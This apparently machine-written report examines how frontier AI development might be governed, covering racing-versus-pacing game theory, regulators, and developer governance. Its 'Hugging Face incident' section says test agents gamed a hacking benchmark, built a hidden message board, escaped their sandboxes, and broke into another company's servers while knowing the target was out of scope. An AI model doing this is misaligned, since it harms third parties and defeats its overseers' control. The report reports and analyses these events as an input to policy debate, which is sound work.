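# New organisational forms for governing and coordinating powerful AI development

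## What is being built, by whom, and what kinds of organisation exist

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Such a system can write software, summarise documents and answer questions in most fields. When its developer connects it to tools such as a web browser, it can also carry out long tasks with little supervision, and engineers then call it an agent. The technology improves quickly, so a frontier model may look ordinary a year later.

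A small number of companies, most of them American, train these systems. As of 19 November 2026, their newest models included Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, Google's Hydrogen and Neon, and Qwen4 Max from the Chinese company Alibaba, according to Zvi's newsletter *AI #195*. The law firm Holland & Knight also counts Elon Musk's SpaceX among the frontier laboratories. A "frontier developer" is any company or other body that trains frontier AI.

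Development is the work of producing a model. The company first trains it on a very large body of data, then trains it further by having it attempt tasks and strengthening whatever behaviour earned a high score (reinforcement learning), and tests it along the way. Deployment means putting the model to use, first among the company's own staff (internal use) and then among customers or the public (release). Release can come months after internal use begins, or never, and a rule that takes effect only at release does not apply to a model before then. Anthropic had three unreleased models in the autumn of 2026, with training runs that ended between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

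### AI systems that help to build AI systems

Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI systems to build more capable AI systems, which then do the same. The idea goes back at least to I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a sufficiently advanced machine could improve its own design and rapidly surpass human intelligence (*RSI Is the New AGI*). People now use the term for both the process and its end point, and much of the disagreement about it comes from confusing the two. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) uses it for the end point, a system that designs and develops its own successor without human involvement. Anthropic wrote that it had not reached that point and that reaching it was not inevitable. Three months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), used the term for the process as well, and wrote that it was starting to happen across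 the industry.

Progress in AI could speed up further progress. Building a frontier model takes engineering (writing code, running the computers, overseeing training) and research (choosing experiments and interpreting the results). If AI takes over part of this work, the next model arrives sooner and can take over a larger part.

Anthropic's own figures suggest that AI now does much of the company's engineering. Its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The company also tests each new model by asking it to make the training code for a small AI model run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026; a skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. These tasks have a fixed goal and a clear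 score, and Anthropic reported that large gaps remained in choosing which goals to pursue. It also said that an eightfold rise in code per engineer almost certainly overstated the real gain in productivity.

The best outside measurement comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, whose staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. They estimated that scores for Anthropic's models had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, The Indian Express reported. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI assistance, though people still directed the research.

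Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, pointed out that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that the reviewers found most informative, so outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning. Sceptics cited in Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* added that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing even faster than its models' abilities. METR ruled out training compute, whereas the sceptics pointed to spending on compute as a whole. On this evidence, progress at one company has sped up and AI is probably the main cause, but the speed-up could be anything from slight to nearly threefold.

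*Iron Makes Iron*, whose author works at OpenAI, also objects to treating all use of AI to improve AI as one danger. The practice is old in the field. The paper opposes outright the much narrower practice of letting AI control the development of its successors with little practical human oversight.

### Why developers say that safety work lags

Safety work here means alignment research (getting a system to pursue the aims its developers intend), together with monitoring, testing and security. Much of it consists of studying a particular model and fixing the problems found, so when models improve faster, there is less time for each one. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, said that the rate of progress determines how quickly the risks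 from advanced models grow.

During 2026, developers repeatedly said that AI development might have to slow down for safety work to keep up. On 4 June, Anthropic wrote that the world would benefit from having "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development" so that alignment research could keep up, Scientific American reported. On 26 August, OpenAI committed to keeping safeguards ahead of risks, by pacing the development of capabilities if necessary. Amodei's September essay called for slower progress for the same reason.

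One case provides some evidence of the lag apart from these statements. Anthropic sets itself an early-warning threshold for the automation of its research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. So nearly four months after 15 July, the company and its reviewers still did not fully agree on whether the models had crossed it.

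There are two reasons not to take the developers entirely at their word. First, companies benefit when people think their products are improving at a startling rate, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that November. The Wharton professor Ethan Mollick saw "some marketing" in its June publication, alongside sincere belief. Second, AI can speed up safety research too. In an experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026, Claude agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models. Whether safety work can keep pace depends a good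 deal on how often such results carry over, which nobody has measured yet.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets, though nobody had told them to. The fullest accounts are OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the longer technical report that accompanied it, and *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research.

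The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures whether a model can find and use security flaws in software. In each task, an agent must break into a target program and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. OpenAI ran the test on isolated computers (sandboxes) and left off safeguards that its public products have, to measure the models' full ability. It intended the agents to work alone. There were 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and METR found that the agents who first looked for ways to cheat usually had a task that was impossible as set.

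Around 8 July OpenAI launched tens of thousands of these agents. Some that were stuck found that they could pass messages through a software service the sandboxes shared, and they turned it into a message board. Flaws in the same service let them reach the internet. By 13 July roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. They divided the work among themselves, and some risked failing their own task by running experiments to gather information for the others.

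About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, which lasted from 11 to 13 July. They ran code on dozens of the company's servers, took credentials, and copied private code and a limited amount of internal data. Some agents noted in their written reasoning that the target was "potentially outside intended scope" but went ahead anyway.

OpenAI and METR describe the agents' motive a little differently. OpenAI said a primary motive was to find solutions online. METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked, since they already had a way to produce the flags and assumed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

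Most of the activity came from a research model that a few OpenAI staff used internally and that the company never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sold to customers, played a smaller part.

OpenAI had several chances to catch the behaviour earlier. According to its technical report, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, but the staff on call advised that stopping it was unnecessary. In early July heavy agent traffic brought down the shared service. OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing on 7 July, though the leaders who handled the outage did not yet understand what the messages meant.

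Hugging Face was the first to disclose the break-in, on 16 July. It attributed the attack to an autonomous agent system but did not know which model was behind it, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). On 19 July an automated alert notified OpenAI of unusual activity inside its own systems, which the agents had also attacked. The next day OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company, which had already replaced two of the credentials after the break-in. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July. It had taken OpenAI a week after the attack ended to connect its own models with it.

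The evidence is stronger for some parts of this story than for others. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI and drew on about 1,300 agent transcripts, so the account of what the agents did does not rest on the company's word alone. But OpenAI chose which dates the investigation covered and could redact non-public information, and the researchers had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they described as often unreliable. They did not examine how OpenAI handled the warnings, so the only account of that comes from OpenAI itself.

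The direct damage was small, but OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", and later proposals cite it because of what it suggests about stronger systems. Amodei gave it as one of his two reasons for slowing down, and argued that a more capable group of agents with the same disposition could have done catastrophic harm.

### What an organisational form is

The literature review *Advanced AI Governance* includes AI companies, states, standard-setting bodies and international organisations among the actors that could shape advanced AI, and covers proposals both to use existing institutions and to create new ones. Comparing these institutions requires looking beyond their names and purposes to their organisational form, meaning the rules for who makes decisions, who appoints and removes the decision-makers, and how the rules change.

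How an AI developer is organised can matter more than anyone's good intentions. Suppose a chief executive wants to hold back a finished model that looks unsafe. That decision lasts only as long as the people who can dismiss the chief executive tolerate it. Even if the company has promised to hold such models back, whoever has the power to rewrite the promise can remove it.

Five forms already exist in large numbers, with many local variations:

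- In an ordinary company, managers decide under a board of directors, shareholders elect and can remove the directors, and changes to the charter generally need the consent of both.
- In a nonprofit, a board decides in the service of a stated purpose, often chooses its own successors because there are no shareholders, and can usually amend its own rules within limits that the law sets.
- In a government agency, officials decide within the powers that a statute gives them, elected leaders usually appoint the people at the top, and the legislature can rewrite the statute.
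- In a self-regulatory organisation, such as FINRA for US brokers, a body that an industry funds writes and enforces rules for its members, who commonly elect part of its board, and a government agency often has to approve any change to the rules.
- In a treaty body, delegates of the member states decide, each state appoints and recalls its own delegates, and the states change the rules by agreeing to amend the treaty.

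Coordinating frontier AI would involve seven jobs, and a single organisation need not do them all:

- controlling a developer, so that someone can overrule commercial pressure inside the company;
- agreeing on pace, so that competitors can slow down together;
- checking compliance, so that outsiders know what developers actually do;
- setting and enforcing standards, including the power to stop an unsafe system;
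- coordinating governments, whose companies and armed forces compete across borders;
- building jointly, through one project that several companies or states share;
- being founded in time, with rules that can still change as the technology does.

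## Deciding whether a new organisation is needed

The argument that powerful AI needs a new kind of organisation has four steps, and it can fail at any of them:

1. If every developer builds frontier AI as fast as it can, all of them end up worse off than if they had slowed down together, and so does everyone else.
2. No developer can afford to slow down alone, because its rivals would take its customers and its lead.
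3. No existing body has the access, expertise, legal authority, speed and geographical reach to get developers to slow down together.
4. Therefore somebody has to design a new one.

The first two steps describe a coordination problem, in which parties acting separately produce a result they would all prefer to avoid. How much each developer stands to gain or lose determines whether developers face such a problem and what would solve it.

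### An example with two developers

Suppose two developers each choose between racing (building as fast as possible) and pacing (limiting how fast capabilities advance so that safety work can keep up). The illustrative numbers below show the overall value of each outcome to one developer.

| | The other developer paces | The other developer races |
|---|---|---|
| This developer paces | 8 | 3 |
| This developer races | 10 | 5 |

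Each developer gains two points by racing, whatever the other does. It gets 10 instead of 8 if the other paces, and 5 instead of 3 if the other races. So both race and get 5 each, when both could have had 8 by pacing. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Talking does not solve it, because a developer that promised to pace would still gain two points by breaking the promise.

A penalty can make pacing the better choice. Suppose an outside body catches a racing developer with probability q and then imposes a penalty P. The expected penalty for racing is qP, so pacing is the better choice when qP is at least 2. A penalty of 4 is enough if inspectors catch half of all racing, but it has to be 20 if they catch only a tenth. That may be more than anyone can collect, since a company cannot lose more than it owns. If a court can take at most 10, which is everything a developer earns by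 racing alone, inspectors must catch at least one case in five, even if the law sets a higher penalty.

If the value of mutual pacing rises from 8 to 11, perhaps because slower development would spare both developers a ruinous accident, the result is an assurance game, in which each developer does best by doing what it expects the other to do. Pacing is worth more than racing if the other paces (11 against 10), and racing is worth more if the other races (5 against 3). If a developer thinks the other will pace with probability p, pacing is worth 11p + 3(1 − p) and racing is worth 10p + 5(1 − p), so pacing is the rational choice once p reaches two thirds. No punishment is needed, and a forum in which developers disclose their plans and learn to trust each other may suffice. A weak penalty still helps, since the required p falls from two thirds to one third if qP is 1.

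The kind of organisation needed depends on the kind of game developers are in. Developers in a prisoner's dilemma need inspectors and someone with the legal power to punish, while those in an assurance game may need little more than a place to meet and reliable information about what the others are doing.

The heads of two developers have spoken as though they were in an assurance game. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) recounts an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, in which an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. These statements are weak evidence. A developer in a prisoner's dilemma gains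 whenever a rival slows down, so it would also have reason to make them.

### How the size of the risk changes the game

The same two economists, Fudenberg and Koh (2026), have since built a fuller model of the problem in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. Two firms can each change their speed of development at any moment, from zero (pausing) to one (racing). Safety work advances at a fixed speed g, slower than the firms' top speed. Once the more capable firm gets ahead of safety, there is a chance at every moment of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. This chance can stay constant or grow as the gap widens. A firm's profit rises at rate α as its own capability advances and falls at rate β as its rival's advances.

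The outcome depends on a number that they call the effective hazard. It is the fixed level of risk that would make endless racing worth exactly as much to a firm as it is under the changing risk in the model. There are three ranges:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm gains by changing course alone, and permanent pacing is not.
- Between that value and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria, and which one occurs depends on what each firm expects of the other.
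- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and constant racing is not.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = ½, the boundaries lie at 0.5 and 1. Fudenberg and Koh work through a case at 0.9, where one firm has a small lead and its rival never slows down. If the leader pauses alone until the rival catches up and then resumes racing, it earns 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit, about 1.5% less than the 0.3448 it would earn by racing from the start.

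The lowest range matters for the first premise because both firms earn more there by racing than by pacing, so they have no coordination problem to solve. But the model includes only profits. A disaster would also harm people who own no part of either firm, so the public can lose from a race that benefits both firms. In that case, a club of developers would have no reason to act, and any restraint would have to come from a body that answers to the public.

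Most disagreement about the first premise arises because nobody can measure the effective hazard. The Hugging Face break-in did little direct damage. It was not an isolated event, since OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). But the claim that incidents of this size will lead to a disaster that ruins everyone is still a forecast.

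Others reject the first premise because they want their own country to win. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes their view that an actor, usually the US government, should above all speed up its own development, avoid rules that would slow it, and try to slow its competitors. The paper argues that this policy faces severe problems even if key parts of its supporters' worldview are correct. Other critics, whom Fudenberg and Koh cite, suspect that government intervention would mainly protect the profits of the leading firms.

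### What rivals know about each other

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms can hold each other to an agreed pace without an outside body. Each sees what the other does and threatens to race forever if the other ever departs from that pace. This threat works if the risk stays under a certain ceiling and keeping to the pace is worth at least as much to each firm as racing.

Secrecy weakens the threat, because a firm that breaks the agreement can build up a lead with unreleased models before its rival finds out. Fudenberg and Koh show that at intermediate risk, pacing can last only if this delay is short enough, while at high enough risk it can last however long the delay is. An organisation could therefore make pacing possible just by revealing what developers have built internally. This result may be too optimistic, because it assumes that a model creates no risk until its developer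 deploys it, whereas the Hugging Face attack came mostly from an unreleased research model.

*Racing to Ruin* treats a firm's decision to stop as permanent and examines how outcomes depend on how far each firm trusts the other to be rational. With little trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With moderate trust, stopping at once and racing to disaster are both possible. With high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. At moderate levels of trust, detecting a rival's stop faster can do harm, because it tempts a firm to let its rival stop first.

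*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is much more pessimistic. It assumes that whoever finishes first gains a sizeable advantage, and finds that players then race however large the shared catastrophe would be. The disagreement is partly about how much winning is worth. Fear of disaster can restrain a leading developer that would gain somewhat higher profits, but it may not restrain one that would gain an advantage its rivals could never win back. In that case, an organisation would have to change what the winner gains.

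The best-known model of such a race is much older. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) suppose that n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, since precautions slow it down, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely, where e is the "enmity" between teams.

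When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, a team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when s = μ/(en). If that formula gives more than 1, teams choose full safety.

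With μ = 1 and full enmity (e = 1), two teams each choose a safety of one half, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, the chance is 80%. With two teams and enmity of one half, both choose full safety and the chance of disaster falls to zero. Armstrong and his co-authors conclude that merging teams, or building trust between them, usually makes the race safer.

Transparency makes pacing easier when firms can react to each other, because they can use what they know to enforce restraint. Teams in the older model cannot use this knowledge the same way because they choose once and can never respond, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes in calling it a static game. If the two fully hostile teams in that model know each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from one half to two thirds, because a team with a close rival cuts corners to stay ahead.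 An organisation that published a ranking of developers' capabilities without any way to respond to a breach might therefore make things worse.

The model also makes the strong assumptions that there is one winner, that only the winner's AI can do harm, that a disaster is equally bad for every team, and that no team can inspect another or sign an agreement. It explains well why competition can reduce safety, but it is little help in estimating how much safety real developers would give up.

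### What happened when developers slowed down alone

OpenAI slowed down several times in 2026 without waiting for a rival to do the same. On 7 August it said that its upcoming model, Astra, might have dangerous hacking abilities and that it would delay the release. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes this as possibly the first time a frontier laboratory had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risk. A White House official said that OpenAI had volunteered the plan.

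Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a wider slowdown. The company had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold. The new security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and monitoring alone used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. Smaller training runs and work on customer products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August and announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) on 1 September that it would release the model soon.

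OpenAI paused training a second time in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reported that this time OpenAI also stopped using its most advanced models internally. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, with internet access barred. Later that month, METR and Redwood Research reported that they had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in a review earlier in the year. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the two evaluators had not verified this.

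OpenAI also held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) cites this as an example of what the company does when it needs more time to meet its safety standards, and acknowledges that the new requirements slow releases.

These episodes count against the second premise, at least in its absolute form. OpenAI gave up weeks of training and a product launch despite fierce competition, and no rival had promised to do the same. But the pauses were short, they did not affect the products that bring in money, and OpenAI alone decided when they could end. Both training pauses followed a security failure, so they look more like repairs than like pacing, which would continue for as long as safety work lagged. And GPT-6.2 Astra was already among OpenAI's newest models by 19 November, so holding back its predecessor did not stop the company from competing for long.

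Anthropic's record offers mixed evidence. The company had committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their abilities outran its ability to control them. In February 2026 it withdrew that commitment in an update to its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that sets out its safety rules. Its explanation began with the case of a single developer that pauses, which is the second premise in the company's own words. This is the year's most direct support for the premise, because a developer removed a written promise on those grounds. The stated reason warrants some caution, though, because it was convenient for a company that stood to profit from the change.

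Anthropic later slowed down anyway. Amodei wrote in October that the company had held its Mythos model back from February to June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical post on a technology blog. On 30 November he announced that the company had delayed the first phase of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. No incident prompted the delay, which makes it closer to pacing than either of OpenAI's training pauses. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, the delay let the company move staff to security work, where they found and fixed over 18,000 problems.

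Amodei also promised that for 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic would not use it for research aimed at making future models more capable. He wants the whole industry to wait 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thought Anthropic's 14 days absurdly short. He assumed, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of models would pass before AI reached a critical level, which would bring the total wait to 84 days.

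Outsiders cannot check any of this. As Tech Trenches pointed out, Anthropic is the only source for both the original training date and the new one, and it alone decides which research counts as safety work and is therefore exempt from the 14-day rule. The blog still thinks some delay took place, because Anthropic had already disclosed one in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. Anthropic also warned in the prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. Investors did not seem worried on the day of the announcement, when the shares rose by about 8% in early trading, though index funds also had to buy the stock that day.

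A developer may not need its rivals' agreement in advance if acting alone makes them follow. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls this a "Race to the Top" and gives an example from recruitment. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in those practices. Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that this happens but objects that Anthropic's lead also draws its rivals into a faster race towards superintelligence.

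In the assurance game version of the two-developer example, leading by example works if it raises the other developer's trust above two thirds. In the prisoner's dilemma it achieves nothing, because the other developer gains by racing even when it is certain that the first has slowed down. Amodei's essay asks for legislation as well, rather than relying on example alone.

The second premise is therefore too strong as people usually state it. Developers can slow down alone for weeks, and sometimes for months when they are ahead. But nobody has yet shown that a developer would do so for as long as safety work requires, or while a rival was overtaking it, and outsiders could not tell if it sped up again.

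### What existing public bodies can do

An essay in Just Security, written while the EU's AI Act was still a draft, argues that those with the most power over AI have the least interest in restraining it, which is a reason to doubt existing institutions. Research and computing power have moved from universities and governments to companies. In 2021 the US government spent $1.5 billion on academic AI research outside defence, and Google spent as much on DeepMind alone. Most states hesitate to regulate because they fear driving the industry elsewhere, and international organisations give private companies little room to participate.

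That was a judgement about institutions in general, and several public bodies now deal with frontier AI specifically.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the Commerce Department, which formed it from the US AI Safety Institute in June 2025. CAISI tests models for national-security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. It gets access to them through voluntary agreements with developers, and the department gave it no power to license models or keep them off the market.

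A US executive order of June 2026 deals with the government's access to models before release. Executive orders are a weak foundation for this work because, although they can direct federal agencies, they cannot create fines or a licensing system that Congress has not authorised, and the next president can revoke them.

During the summer of 2026, Washington twice intervened to restrict or delay access to frontier models, first Anthropic's Fable and Mythos and then OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* describes this as improvised regulation by an administration that publicly opposes an AI regulator. Improvised regulation can be quick, but developers cannot predict it or know that rivals will get the same treatment, so it does little to build the trust that an assurance game requires.

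The European Commission has much more legal authority. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, require a company to reduce a serious risk, and order a model off the EU market. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Act applies mainly to models that companies place on the European market, and largely exempts research and development before that point. The Commission judges each provider by its own conduct and has no mandate to set a common pace for competitors.

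The UK AI Security Institute, founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, is a government research body with its own technical staff. It examines frontier models, sometimes before release, when developers agree. It cannot compel access or stop a release, so a developer that disliked its findings could ignore them or stop cooperating.

The necessary abilities exist, but in different places. The UK and US have evaluators whose access depends on developers' goodwill. The EU has legal powers, but they are weakest over work inside the laboratory. The White House can apply pressure quickly, but without settled rules. No single body has all of these abilities, and none is responsible for holding several developers to the same pace, so the third premise is right to that extent.

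A legislature could give an existing institute the powers it lacks, so the lack of those powers does not by itself show that a new organisation is needed. Reform would also have to work less well than starting afresh. The institutes already have experienced staff and working relations with developers, which favours reform, and a new American regulator with binding powers would need an act of Congress just as an expanded CAISI would. The case for a new body is stronger internationally, because a national agency answers to leaders who want their own country's companies to win and is therefore poorly suited to refereeing between nations. Amodei, Hassabis and Altman have each proposed a new body, on three different models. Axios notes that complex certification would be far easier for their companies than for start-ups, and that critics fear regulatory capture, in which the firms end up controlling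 the body that makes their rules.

### Networks and present law as alternatives

In *Network architecture for global AI policy*, a Brookings Institution paper, Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) argue against centralising the international governance of AI in a single body. They write that AI has too many uses and changes too fast for any one government or body to understand it all. Countries also want different things, so a body that included everyone would be limited to the little they all accept, while close allies can cooperate more deeply. Many overlapping forums can try different approaches at the same time, and if one stalls, the others carry on.

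The internet has no central government. Loosely connected organisations set its technical standards, and one of them, ICANN, is a nonprofit corporation that manages domain names. A US agency originally appointed ICANN's board, but after the United States decided to give up its role, the board became accountable to the internet's "stakeholders".

This case is strong for research and testing, where duplication is useful because one institute may find a dangerous ability that another misses. Pacing is different, because one developer that keeps racing can undo the restraint of all the others, and adding more forums does not change that. Kerry and colleagues accept a similar point about military AI, saying that no broad consensus is possible until the United States and China agree. They also concede that the internet's open design spread harmful information and left engineers to add security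 afterwards.

The Brookings paper's own example suggests a compromise. ICANN was once a new organisation, founded for one job, and it works within the network without governing the rest of it. A network for AI could also include a new organisation for a job that nobody else is doing. The paper makes a good case against a single world regulator for AI, but its case against a small body with one task is much weaker.

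The other objection is that the law already covers dangerous products. A company that sells one can face lawsuits, recalls and sometimes prosecution. Even a Just Security essay that proposes a new international agency grants that most laws can govern most uses of AI most of the time. For AI that companies sell to the public, existing law is often enough.

Existing law works less well for the dangers that worry frontier developers most. Compensation comes after the harm, and as the example of the two developers showed, when the damage exceeds what a company owns, a bigger penalty no longer deters and only better detection helps. Product law also barely applies to a model that a company never sells. Computer-crime laws generally require that a person intended the break-in, and nobody had told OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face. Antitrust law may even hinder pacing, since it restricts what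 competitors can agree among themselves.

A legislature could close several of these gaps by rewriting liability law, without founding a new organisation. Developers would then have better reasons to be careful with their own systems, but they would still have no reliable way to find out whether their rivals had slowed down.

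## Choosing who controls a single AI developer

A young AI company can face decisions that matter to far more people than its owners, but be much too small to run itself like a state. Holden Karnofsky described this problem in 2022 in *Ideal governance (for companies, countries and more)*. He wrote that the heads of more than three organisations had struggled to find a standard structure that suited them, and gave the example of an AI company that might end up with a normal commercial product or might transform the world. Karnofsky sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021 and is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, so he has first-hand experience of the problem but is not a neutral judge of either company.

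Karnofsky considered four structures and was unhappy with all of them. In a standard company, investors end up with most of the shares and therefore control the board. He thought it obvious that buying a claim on profits should not entitle people to make decisions that could change the world.

A nonprofit has no shareholders, which makes it hard to raise money. Karnofsky also found it an odd way to govern. He compared most institutions to a funnel. At the wide end are the people the institution is meant to serve, such as voters, who don't follow its work closely but can replace its leaders. At the narrow end is a chief executive who gives the work full attention and answers to others. A nonprofit has hardly any funnel. Its directors are often a fairly random mix of donors, advisers and people the founders liked, and they may answer to nobody and lose touch with events. They then struggle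 to act when they should, and their decisions can be arbitrary. Karnofsky admitted he did not know who belonged at the wide end. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has since proposed investors from around the world.

In many technology companies, one or two founders keep enough votes to control the company permanently, which Karnofsky called essentially a dictatorship. At the other extreme, a company could give everyone in the world a vote. This would work badly while the company was small and few people understood its work, and it is unclear how the company would move from an ordinary structure to a worldwide vote as it grew.

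In practice, he wrote, companies take a common structure, make a few changes and hope to sort out the rest later. He thought this was reasonable given how little anyone knew, but it worried him because rules become harder to redesign as more people gain a stake in them.

### Selection by lot, proportional decisions and resets

Among the less common devices Karnofsky listed for new organisations is sortition, or selection by lot. A country could choose its president by picking 1,000 citizens at random, paying them to study the candidates for several months, and letting them vote. The group would resemble the population, and each member would have a good reason to think hard. An AI company could use such a panel to decide whether to release a model, though its members would have to rely on experts to explain the tests.

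Under proportional decision-making, a group with 20% of the votes controls 20% of the budget, whereas under majority rule a group with 51% controls all of it. Proportional control would let two dissenting directors on a board of seven direct two sevenths of a developer's computing power to safety research. Yes-or-no questions, such as whether to release a model, cannot be divided this way. For these, Karnofsky described a lottery in which an option with 70% of the votes has a 70% chance of winning. The members bargain before the draw, and the majority has a reason to make concessions because each extra vote improves its odds.

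Karnofsky saw that the losers could ask for another draw. This would be a serious flaw for an AI developer, because nobody can fully undo a release. If two of seven directors want to release a model, the chance of release in one draw is 2/7, or about 29%. If they can force a new draw every month, the chance that the model is out after three months is 1 − (5/7)³, or about 64%, even though the other five directors opposed it throughout.

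A third device is a reset every set number of years, when members would choose a new constitution from the ten candidates with the most signatures. A supermajority could cancel one reset, and a larger supermajority could abolish resets. This would address Karnofsky's worry about rules becoming hard to change, but it would also give investors a regular chance to remove any safeguard they disliked.

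None of the developers discussed below uses any of these devices to help control the company. They have all combined familiar structures: boards, share classes, a nonprofit parent, a trust.

### OpenAI as a nonprofit and a capped-profit company

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit. Its board chose its own members, and a majority of directors could do anything that the law and the organisation's charitable purpose allowed.

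Donations could not pay for the computing power that larger models needed, so in March 2019 OpenAI created a company underneath the nonprofit that could take investors' money and give staff a financial stake. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. They could not vote on who sat on the board. The nonprofit's directors still controlled everything and owed their duty to OpenAI's mission, which was set out in a charter. The charter also promised to assist a rival close to success. Dario Amodei, then OpenAI's vice president for research, had written most of it, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*.

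On paper, this dealt with two of Karnofsky's objections. The company could raise money, and its investors could not tell it what to do. But investors and employees now had billions of dollars at stake in the decisions of a board they could not elect.

### The removal and return of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. The other two directors were Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. Nobody outside the board had the legal power to reverse the decision.

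Microsoft had no seat on the board, but it was OpenAI's main investor and supplied its computing power. By Monday it had offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept unless the board resigned. One of them was the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal three days earlier. Staff had a financial motive as well as loyalty, since they held equity in a company worth more than $80 billion. TIME describes a pressure campaign by Microsoft, venture capitalists and staff that restored Altman within five days. Only one of the four directors who had dismissed him, Adam D'Angelo, stayed on the new board.

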